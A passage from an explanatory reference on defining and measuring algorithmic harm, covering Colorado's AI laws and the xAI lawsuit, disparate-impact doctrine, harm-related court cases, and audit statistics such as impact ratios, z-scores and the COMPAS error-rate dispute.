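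xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business beyond its borders, since the act protected any Colorado resident wherever a company built or used the system, and xAI has no office in the state. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California pork-sales law that mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The third claim was that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" were too vague, which invited arbitrary enforcement.

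The equal-protection claim challenged the act's definition of harm. xAI said the act banned discrimination Colorado disliked but permitted discrimination it favoured. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on this point. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex but exempted algorithms designed to advance diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI regulations.

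Both descriptions of the exemption are broader than its text, which covered the use of a system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. For example, an employer could have used software to advertise a job at more colleges. The wording does not obviously protect an employer who then picks from that pool by race. The objection to the "impact" half of the definition is more serious because it would apply even without the exemption.

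### What the 2026 replacement changed

The legislature replaced the act before any court had ruled on these claims. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, senators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, and the Senate gave it final approval on 12 May by 34 votes to 1. The new bill removes the term "algorithmic discrimination", the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

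In their place, the Colorado General Assembly made a person's rights depend on an "adverse outcome". The term covers two kinds of decision. The first denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, their selection for it or their pay for it. The second gives someone materially worse prices or terms than similarly situated consumers receive, if those terms are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. Neither kind has to involve a mistake, a protected characteristic or a breach of any other law.

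If covered software materially influenced the decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request further information, correct inaccurate personal data and get human review. In the hiring example, all 77 applicants the recruiter did not choose to interview would have these rights, including those any fair process would have rejected.

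This trigger is much easier to apply because an employer knows whom it turned down, whereas establishing unlawful discrimination may take a statistician and a lawyer. The new act also helps people with problems other than discrimination, such as a résumé parser that misread a date. The change removes the text that the equal-protection claim attacked. It would affect the claim about business beyond Colorado's borders least, since the new act still protects job applicants who live in the state.

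The 2024 act already required notice after an unfavourable decision, together with a chance to correct data and to appeal, and some of its terms were better for the applicant. It required the deployer to state the principal reasons for the decision, while the new statute requires a description of the decision and of the software's role, which may not amount to a reason. The old act required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible and the delay would not hurt the consumer, while the new one requires review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data now expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so the applicant could correct the dates of her career gap but could not demand a different score for having one.

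The larger problem is that the act does not require anyone to compare outcomes by sex or race. If the software shortlisted men at twice the rate of women, the disparity could go unnoticed even if all 77 notices were accurate and every reviewer properly handled the files they received. Deployers must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance with the act. An auditor who wants to compare outcomes will have to rely on another law or get the employer's consent.

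If someone proves discrimination under existing state law, the new act requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their part in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct, with an exception for developers whose customers misused the product. This should stop a vendor with more bargaining power from passing the whole risk to employers. The act is close to what Chamber of Progress had asked for, in that ordinary civil rights law now defines discrimination, but the legislature did not strengthen that law's test.

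The legislature budgeted for little enforcement. It appropriated $46,190 to the Department of Law for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Discrimination still has a small role in California's ADMT rules. A business must normally offer people a way to opt out of automated decisions or to appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used solely to assess ability to perform in hiring or admissions, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exception therefore has a reason to test its tool.

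### The federal dispute over disparate impact

The Justice Department's position in Colorado is part of a wider federal effort to end disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a rule that appears neutral can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for some jobs, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and it could not show that these requirements mattered for the work.

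Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying an equally useful alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. In a case about the hiring tool, the main dispute would probably be whether career gaps predict poor job performance.

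In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to work towards removing the doctrine from their rules (Executive Order 14281). In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its regulations for organisations that receive its funding. These changes do not amend Title VII, and workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a disparate-impact claim about age against the hiring-software company Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

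Critics of the doctrine argue that it pushes employers to consider race and sex to avoid liability, and that this conflicts with a constitutional guarantee of equal treatment for individuals. They add that outcomes differ between groups for many reasons other than the employer's conduct. They also argue that AI developers will distort accurate models to even out results across groups. The Justice Department's statement on Colorado reflects this argument when it refers to laws that "force AI models to produce false results".

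Defenders reply that software has no intentions to prove. A model can disadvantage women through career gaps, or an ethnic group through postcodes, without anyone choosing that result, and a law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss it. They also point to the business-necessity defence, which lets an employer keep an accurate and relevant predictor even if groups score differently. This defence is a good answer to the charge of false results, although a cautious company might still drop a useful predictor because defending it in court would cost too much.

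Whether a company can lawfully remove a disparity depends largely on how it does so. An employer that stops counting career gaps because they don't predict job performance still applies the same rule to everyone. Adding points to women's scores treats applicants differently by sex, and the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The case is harder when a developer builds several equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. The developer uses data on sex to choose the model, but the model does not use sex to score anyone. If the Constitution forbade this choice, an audit could still find disparities, but a company would have fewer lawful ways to act on the findings.

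The administration also opposes state AI laws in general. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes how Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially pre-empting them. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Its supporters say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, and Polis made a similar point when he signed the 2024 act. Opponents answer that states have long regulated employment, insurance and consumer protection, and that removing their AI laws without a federal replacement would leave many decisions without specific safeguards. An executive order cannot strike down a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Until then, an auditor has to treat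 the state law as binding, subject to any court order that suspends enforcement.

### The definitions compared

| Law | Protected interest | Threshold | Who may sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI and Data Act (lapsed) | An individual's health, property, finances and equal treatment | Any harm, or unjustified adverse differentiation | The minister; prosecutors for offences |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Health, infrastructure, property, environment, fundamental rights | Death or serious harm or disruption; for rights, a breach of protective obligations | National authorities, to which anyone with grounds may complain |
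| EU Product Liability Directive | Life, health, property, non-professional data | Listed damage that a defective product caused | The injured person |
| California SB 53 | Life, physical safety, property, control of frontier models | One of four listed incidents | State attorney general |
| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced) | Equal treatment of protected groups | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | State attorney general |
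| Colorado's 2026 act | Access to jobs, credit, housing and other essentials | Denial or materially worse terms, wrongful or not | State attorney general |
| Title VII, disparate impact | Equal opportunity at work | A disparity that the employer cannot justify, or could reduce by an alternative it refuses | Affected workers; federal agencies, which have largely stopped |

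## Why algorithmic harm is hard to define

A rejected job applicant's lost interview counts as harm under some laws and not under others, and better drafting would remove only part of the disagreement. Algorithms often cause losses that nobody can see or price, or that are trivial for each person. Some errors create a danger that never leads to a loss. It can also be unclear what else contributed to an injury and what would have happened without the software. An auditor who doesn't specify how to treat these cases can report almost as much or as little harm as the client wants.

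### Intangible injury

Courts deal most easily with physical injury and financial loss. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, the legal scholar Sylvia Lu (2025) argues that much of the damage algorithms do is to dignity and liberty instead. She sorts it into four types: eroding privacy, undermining autonomy, diminishing equality and impairing safety. When a camera records a shopper's face, for example, she may not discover the problem unless someone later uses the data to steal her identity. Lu says US courts have not consistently recognised intangible injuries to privacy, especially future ones.

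Psychological injury is more familiar to courts, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded damages for it in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She testified that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure. Her lawyers blamed design features that keep people watching, such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, a feed with no end. It was the first US social media addiction case to reach a verdict, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

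In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta, which owns Instagram, had been negligent in designing or operating the platform and had failed to warn users adequately. They found that each failing was "a substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. They did not have to name a diagnosis or a feature, whereas the EU's product liability rules require medically recognised damage. The verdict shows that a jury can accept psychological harm without a physical injury, but it gives an auditor little idea of how much anxiety counts as harm or which feature to test.

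The size of the award also does little to help define the harm. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendants rather than measure the plaintiff's loss.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the K.G.M. verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, quotes her finding that the evidence on Instagram's design features was sufficient. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, and Meta's appeal was still pending in early November.

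More than 3,000 similar cases are pending in the same California proceeding. The court picks test cases to show both sides how juries react and what a claim is worth, but most test cases have settled. Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers before opening statements in November. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that such settlements leave the relevant questions unanswered.

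### Small losses that add up

Lu is mainly concerned with small harms that accumulate. One app's record of a person's movements reveals little, but a data broker who combines records from many apps and websites can reconstruct much of that person's private life. A teenager wouldn't complain about a recommendation algorithm that keeps her online slightly longer one night, but months of this may lead to compulsive use. Lu adds that the problem is worse when opacity prevents people from detecting the small harms and weak accountability means nobody has to correct them.

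She proposes disclosure duties, new individual rights, and impact assessments that count cumulative effects. Companies would need a person's consent for uses that she thinks inevitably violate civil rights, such as emotion recognition. For low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations, a right to opt out might be enough.

Small effects can add up to harm in two ways, which call for different evidence. Many small effects may together harm one person. To detect this, an auditor has to follow individuals over time and often across companies, because each company may correctly find that its own effect is negligible. Small losses may also be spread across many people, as when a billing error takes $2 from each of 100,000 customers and hurts none of them badly. A sample of bills is enough to detect the error, but no customer has much reason to sue over $2.

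A total can also mislead. Taking $20,000 from each of ten people would cause the same $200,000 loss as the billing error, but most people would consider it much worse. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern consider how to combine harms across people and uncertain outcomes, and warn that simply taking the expected value can give counterintuitive answers. An auditor should report how many people lost how much, as well as the total.

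Lu's typology works better as a checklist of interests to examine than as a test of whether harm has occurred. She describes harms as making an interest worse off than it would have been "if the harms had not taken place", which is circular. She defines algorithmic harm as issues arising from AI that diminish civil rights and democratic values, a definition that would be hard to check against a company's records. She also says algorithmic harms contributed to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, an event with many other causes.

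### Risk that has not materialised

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, sold businesses a product that compared consumers' names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In 2011 a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because he was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,300. An appeals court reduced the total from over $60 million to about $40 million.

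The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) then divided the class, by five votes to four, according to whether TransUnion had sent the alert to anyone. During the seven months at issue, the company had given businesses misleading reports on 1,853 people, including Ramirez. The Court held that they had suffered something close to defamation and had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but both sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent their reports to potential creditors in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their situation to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

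The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might send the alerts out later. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he hits her car, but she has no claim if she gets home safely. A risk that is imminent and substantial enough can justify an injunction, which is a court order to prevent the harm. It cannot by itself support damages, at least unless living with the risk causes a separate injury such as emotional distress.

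Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had already decided that such errors deserved redress. The risk was also not remote, since nearly 23% of the class had their reports sent out within seven months. The plaintiffs' claim covered 46 months, and they pointed out that all of them had asked for their files, which people seldom do unless they plan a purchase that involves a credit check. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a serious argument but thought the inference too weak, because the lawyers could have asked class members whether their reports had been sent out.

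The ruling limits who can claim damages in federal court. State courts can still apply their own rules of standing, and the ruling does not make the unsent alerts acceptable. One faulty matching rule produced all 8,185 alerts, and an audit is most useful if it finds such a rule before the reports go out. The auditor should still distinguish the 8,185 misleading alerts from the 1,853 people with known disclosures and from the number of refused sales, which is unknown because Ramirez offered no evidence at trial about what had happened to anyone else.

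In a more recent case, a life insurer rejected James Healy, who was healthy, because a report from Milliman included another person's liver disease and diabetes. Milliman compiles medical histories for life insurers and marks each item with a green, yellow or red flag. It sometimes matches records to an applicant by a similar name even when the social security numbers differ. Healy identified 311,226 reports with conflicting social security numbers and at least one yellow or red flag. Milliman replied that a conflict does not prove an error, since an applicant's own records may carry the number of the relative who holds the insurance.

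In *Healy v. Milliman, Inc*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that once a court has certified a class seeking damages, there must be evidence that every member was injured, even before trial. That evidence can be circumstantial, and the lower court must now decide whether the conflicting numbers are enough. An auditor could estimate how many of the 311,226 suspicious reports list someone else's illness by checking a random sample against the original medical records.

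### Harm to groups

Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and software shortlists 20 of the men and 10 of the women for interviews. At the men's rate, ten more women would have had interviews, but nobody can say which ten of the 90 rejected women they would have been. On average, each of the 90 lost a one-in-nine chance of an interview. There can therefore be strong evidence that the software disadvantaged women even if no individual woman can show that she would otherwise have had an interview. The figure of ten also assumes that the employer could interview 40 people. If it could interview only 30, equal rates would have given five more women an interview.

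Other harms to groups involve more than lost chances. Lu's examples include a facial recognition system that misidentified members of racial minorities as shoplifters. A person from one of these minorities may start to avoid a shop that uses the system even though its staff have never stopped her, so a list of wrongful stops would not include her.

Courts are poorly suited to collective harm because they mostly decide claims by identified people. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty Australian lawyers, academics and policy advocates about lawsuits over automated decisions. They concluded that such lawsuits can expose injustice and prompt reform but do not easily address collective, systemic harm. An auditor can report that a group was harmed without identifying the victims. That is enough to justify changing the software, but paying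 compensation also requires deciding how to divide the money among people who may or may not have lost anything.

### Several contributing causes

Meta argued that the content K.G.M. watched had injured her, and that Instagram's design features had merely led her to it. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for content that users post. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to end the case on the basis of Section 230. Judge Kuhl held that infinite scroll could itself be a cause of harm, even if it worked by drawing the user towards harmful content. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the court repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, and Kuhl later found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content".

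K.G.M. had also used several platforms with similar features. An expert witness, Bagot, concluded that features such as autoplay could cause the kind of mental harm she described. This is evidence of general causation, meaning that a product can cause an injury. Kuhl left the jury to decide the separate question of whether it had caused K.G.M.'s injury. Under California's "substantial factor" test, a contributing cause must be more than trivial but need not be the only one. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, a 70–30 split. The split reflects the jurors' judgement, since no experiment could have measured it for one person.

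Under a stricter and more familiar test, conduct causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened "but for" that conduct. This test gives odd results when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an employer runs two screening programs, either of which can end an application, and both reject a woman because of her career gap. If the employer had switched off either program, the other would still have rejected her, so under the "but for" test neither program harmed her.

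Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the social media companies have decent defences on causation, because a plaintiff can hardly show that one specific feature injured her. An auditor with a company's cooperation can get better evidence, for example by switching autoplay off for a random half of accounts and comparing the two halves. This would measure autoplay's average effect on current users, but not its effect on K.G.M. years ago.

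### Choosing a baseline

Deciding whether an algorithm harmed someone requires comparing her outcome with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can reverse the answer. Personalised pricing, in which software estimates the most each customer will pay, is an example. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a reply to critics of their 2025 book of the same name, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) accept that personalisation benefits consumers in many ways. They argue that it becomes harmful when people lack information or have behavioural biases, because an algorithm can then tailor its offers to their mistakes.

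For example, a shop that normally sells a product for $80 might start charging each customer $2 less than the most she would pay.

| Customer | Real value to her | Value she believes | Gain or loss at $80 | Gain or loss at a personalised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, keen | $100 | $100 | +$20 | +$2 (pays $98) |
| Informed, less keen | $50 | $50 | $0 (does not buy) | +$2 (pays $48) |
| Mistaken | $60 | $100 | −$20 | −$38 (pays $98) |

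Personalisation leaves the keen customer and the mistaken one each $18 worse off than under the single price, and the less keen customer slightly better off. Only the mistaken customer ends up worse off than if she had bought nothing. Bar-Gill and Sunstein call consumers like her "unsophisticated" and consider them especially vulnerable.

Their reply to critics also discusses the drawbacks of forbidding personalisation and whether their preferred remedies are feasible. The table shows both problems. A ban would price the less keen customer out again. To protect only the mistaken customer, a regulator would have to know that the product is really worth $60 to her, even though she behaves exactly like someone who values it at $100.

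Researchers have tried to write the comparison down exactly. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm relative to a default action. Their definition needs a causal model of the decision, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person (its utility), and a choice of default. In simplified form:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

The formula compares what happened to a person with an estimate of what would have happened to the same person under the default action. If the default would have been better, the difference is the harm; otherwise, the harm is zero. E is the expected value, an average over everything that remains uncertain. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in average utility. A system can therefore improve the average outcome while harming many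 people, and the average alone does not show this harm.

The default action used to judge harm can be something other than doing nothing. Someone who asks whether a drug harmed a patient may be comparing it with no treatment or with the usual drug. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and argue that using the same one in every situation would sometimes give counterintuitive answers.

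*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default utility, a level of well-being that counts as normal in the context. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes a worse outcome for her in place of a better one and leaves her below that level. Withholding an employee's wages therefore harms her, but deciding against a surprise bonus does not. The definition can also deal better with cases like the two screening programs, because it relies on a fuller theory of causation than the "but for" test. But someone still has to decide what is normal, just as someone has to choose the default action in Richens and colleagues' approach.

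A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates how this choice affects an audit. The agency's algorithm leads it to investigate 400 claimants who have done nothing wrong. Caseworkers would have wrongly investigated 500, including 150 of the same people.

| Baseline | Worse off because of the algorithm | Spared by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 400 | 0 |
| Caseworkers' decisions | 250 (400 − 150) | 350 (500 − 150) |

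If each wrongful investigation counts as a loss of one unit, the algorithm does 250 units of harm and 350 of benefit compared with the caseworkers, a net gain of 100. The agency could truthfully announce that it had cut wrongful investigations by a fifth, but it would also be true that the algorithm had put 250 people under investigation whom caseworkers would have left alone, and a newspaper could report that instead.

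The 150 people are no worse off than before, but they still went through an investigation they did not deserve. If one of them complains, the agency cannot justify the investigation by showing that a caseworker would have made the same mistake. For complaints and compensation, the baseline should be the decision the person was entitled to. Comparing the algorithm with caseworkers is the right way to decide whether to replace them, provided the agency does not treat their record as acceptable. If the caseworkers had singled out foreigners, an algorithm that did so slightly less would look like an improvement even though it still singled them out.

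The overlap of 150 is also the hardest number to obtain. The totals of 400 and 500 alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to 400 people being worse off. Narrowing that range would require caseworkers to judge the same claims without seeing the algorithm's output, preferably before the agency reassigns them. Even then, the overlap would be an estimate, because another team would have picked somewhat different people.

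### A working definition

The following definition is this reference's own synthesis of these cases and theories, and no court or legislature has adopted it. An algorithmic harm is a setback to a protected interest of a person or group, compared with a stated baseline, to which the design or use of an automated system contributed. An audit that uses it has to document four things:

- **Protected interest:** what the person or group stood to lose, such as income, health, privacy or equal treatment, and which law or policy protects it.
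- **Setback:** evidence that the interest actually suffered, with the number of people and the size of the loss. Risks that have not materialised belong in a separate count.
- **Stated baseline:** the comparison, which the auditor fixes before seeing the results.
- **Causal contribution:** evidence that the system made more than a trivial difference, even if other causes did too.

The definition sets no minimum severity and does not require fault. An employer may be able to justify a harm that meets the definition, and a company may have a legal defence. The definition largely moves the difficulty into the words "protected" and "baseline", but two auditors who disagree can at least find out which word they disagree about.

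Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from the mid-2010s, is the easiest of three test cases. It compared welfare records with annual income from the tax office and often spread that income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have claimed too much. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government demanded money back. Critical tribunal decisions, press reports and inquiries by the ombudsman and the senate failed to stop the scheme, but a class action led to a settlement, which set no binding precedent. According to Fraser and Stardust, the government agreed to repay over A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debt notices.

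The protected interests include the recipients' money and their legal entitlement to benefits. The right baseline is what each person owed on her actual fortnightly income, so if someone owed A$200 and was billed A$2,000, the financial setback is A$1,800. People who never paid their withdrawn debts did not lose that money, but the government had sent them a false demand, so their position differs from that of the 6,332 people in TransUnion. Causation is clear if the audit covers the whole scheme, but an audit of the code alone might have found only that the software averaged incomes as officials intended.

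Whether personalised pricing counts as harm under this definition depends on the case. The keen customer in the table has suffered a setback of $18 compared with a single price, but the law does not generally protect an interest in paying the same as everyone else. She has a stronger case if the price depends on her ethnicity, or if it shuts her out of something essential such as insurance. The natural baseline for the mistaken customer is what she would have done with accurate information. She would not have bought the product, so her loss is $38. This loss counts as harm only if consumer law protects her from that kind of mistake, and the auditor also needs evidence that the algorithm exploited it. If the shop's advertising had misled everyone equally, the algorithm would account for only the $18 it added to the price.

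In K.G.M.'s case, the protected interest is mental health, and the setback is the anxiety and depression she described. The baseline is harder to define. If it is a childhood without Instagram, the harm would include any harm from its content. The court's instruction to ignore content implies a narrower comparison, with an Instagram that showed similar posts but lacked the features that encouraged compulsive use. The claim about warnings needs another baseline, in which her mother knew of the dangers. Her mother testified that she would then never have given her daughter a phone. The jury accepted that the design and the missing warnings each contributed substantially to the harm.

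If the higher court decides on appeal that Section 230 protects Meta, the company will escape liability, but this analysis will not change, because the evidence that Meta's design injured K.G.M. will be just as strong. If the court instead rules that the evidence of causation was inadequate, the fourth part of the definition will not be met.

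## Turning a legal harm into something measurable

An auditor has to turn the wrong described in anti-discrimination law into a comparison of numbers. In the running example, hiring software marks applicants down for career gaps. This may be disparate impact under US employment law, so the auditor has to find out whether the tool selects women less often than men, and by how much. The auditor must first decide what counts as being selected, and from which pool of people.

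In hiring, selection could mean a place on the shortlist, an interview or a job offer. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their work at the audit firm Eticas.ai in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They warn that figures for the model alone show who was ranked highly but not who received or accepted an offer, and that human decisions before and after the model can change the outcome considerably. An auditor testing whether the tool is at fault should measure selection at the shortlist, where the tool's output takes effect, while an auditor testing whether the employer discriminates has to follow applicants through to the offer.

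The pool of people who could have seen an advertisement matters just as much. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) cites an investigation of Facebook by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that women made up only 6% of the audience for mechanics' job advertisements in France. To turn this share into rates, an auditor would divide the number of women who saw the advertisements by the number who could have seen them, and do the same for men. If equal numbers of men and women were using the platform, men were about 16 times as likely to see the advertisements.

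Pooling data from different jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose an employer selects half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of all applicants for office jobs, and treats men and women identically in each. If 400 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 300 women apply to the office, the employer selects 37% of the men and 20% of the women overall. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, which ISO/IEC (2023) list among the data problems in a technical report on bias in AI. Calculating selection rates separately for each job avoids it.

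### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

With those points settled, the auditor can calculate two figures:

selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people in that group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact. The rule helps an agency decide which employers to look at, but it does not settle whether any of them broke the law.

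The ratio takes no account of chance. For that, auditors and courts use a significance test, most simply the z-score, which is the gap between two selection rates divided by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. If a tool treated both groups alike, z would fall outside −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. Since a 1977 Supreme Court case about jury selection, US courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

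The table applies both tests to a hypothetical hiring tool at three employers of different sizes. The interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, at the usual 95% level.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 0.38 to 1.50 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.92 | 2.8 |
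| 100,000 | 18,000 of 60,000 (30%) | 11,400 of 40,000 (28.5%) | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 5.1 |

Both tests flag a problem at the middle employer. The small employer breaches the four-fifths rule, but its z-score is within the range expected by chance. One more woman on the shortlist would have raised the ratio to 0.83, and even if the tool treated men and women identically, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in four. The large employer easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet chance would produce a gap like this less than one time in a million.

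The tests disagree because the impact ratio depends only on the two rates, while z also depends on how many people applied. If the rates stay the same, a hundred times as many applicants make z ten times as large. A very large employer will therefore fail a significance test over almost any difference, and a very small one can pass despite a serious difference. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, a gap below the rule of thumb's threshold could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not count if it was based on small numbers.

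For the small employer, an auditor who reported "no evidence of bias" would mislead the reader, because a true ratio of 0.4 would also fit the data. The auditor should instead report that 100 applicants are too few to tell, and either wait for more vacancies or combine several years of records. For the large employer, the gap is real, but it is less clear whether 1.5 percentage points matter. At the men's rate, 600 more women would have made the shortlist, compared with three at the small employer. That seems worth fixing if the fix has few drawbacks, for instance if the tool predicts performance equally well without the career-gap criterion.

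The middle case is also uncertain. Its z-score of 2.8 is good evidence that the true ratio is below 1, but the interval extends to 0.92, so the ratio could still be above 0.8.

An impact ratio can also look harmless depending on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud model clears 99% of citizens' benefit claims and 97% of foreigners'. The ratio of the clearance rates is 0.98, but foreigners are investigated three times as often. When most people escape a burden, the auditor should compare the rates at which each group suffers it.

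Software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 has no selection rate until someone picks a cut-off, so New York City's hiring law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144*, by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at the audit firm Holistic AI, shows how this can hide a disparity. In one of its examples, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores lie closer to the average. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between the two shares is 1. But if the standard deviations are 6 and 14 points and the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it will interview 14% of the widely spread group and 0.6% of the other.

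Filippi and colleagues also examined ten models from a recruitment company, with data on 77,460 candidates. The company used a cut-off of 50 points, which should be close to the median if scores are symmetrical. In three of 20 combinations of a model with either sex or ethnicity, the results breached the four-fifths rule at the real cut-off but not at the median. They propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. Either figure would catch the problem in their example, but unless the auditor weights the cut-offs, both give equal importance to all of them, including ones nobody would use. An auditor who knows that the employer interviews the top tenth of candidates should calculate the ratio at that cut-off instead.

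### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who deserved to be selected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino see this as the reason for requiring the impact ratio, since a company can apply it to a tool already in use. They also consider the ratio misleading on its own, because equal rates don't show that the tool assesses qualifications accurately. Some wrongs are mistakes about a particular person, as when the Dutch benefits office investigated parents who had claimed correctly. To measure those, an auditor has to compare the system's output with the truth, or with the best record of it.

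Four measures do this. They apply to any system that flags people, whether for a job interview or for suspected fraud:

- The false positive rate is the share of people without the relevant trait whom the system flags anyway.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it fails to flag.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the trait.
- Calibration concerns scores. A score is calibrated across groups if it goes with the same real frequency in each of them, for example if 60% of people who score 7 reoffend, whatever their ethnicity.

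ProPublica's audit of the COMPAS reoffending scores started a long argument about which of these matters. The journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
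| Flagged, charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, charged again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not charged again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among defendants who were not charged again, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were, it had more often failed to flag white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended the tool by citing its precision and calibration. A flagged defendant was about equally likely to face a new charge whether Black or white, so a judge could read the score the same way for both.

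Both sets of figures come from the same table and are arithmetically correct. However, Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it should have dropped because they lacked a full two-year follow-up. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It made precision look better than it was but hardly affected the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

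### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the disagreement in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Her explanation is an identity, an equation that holds for every yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

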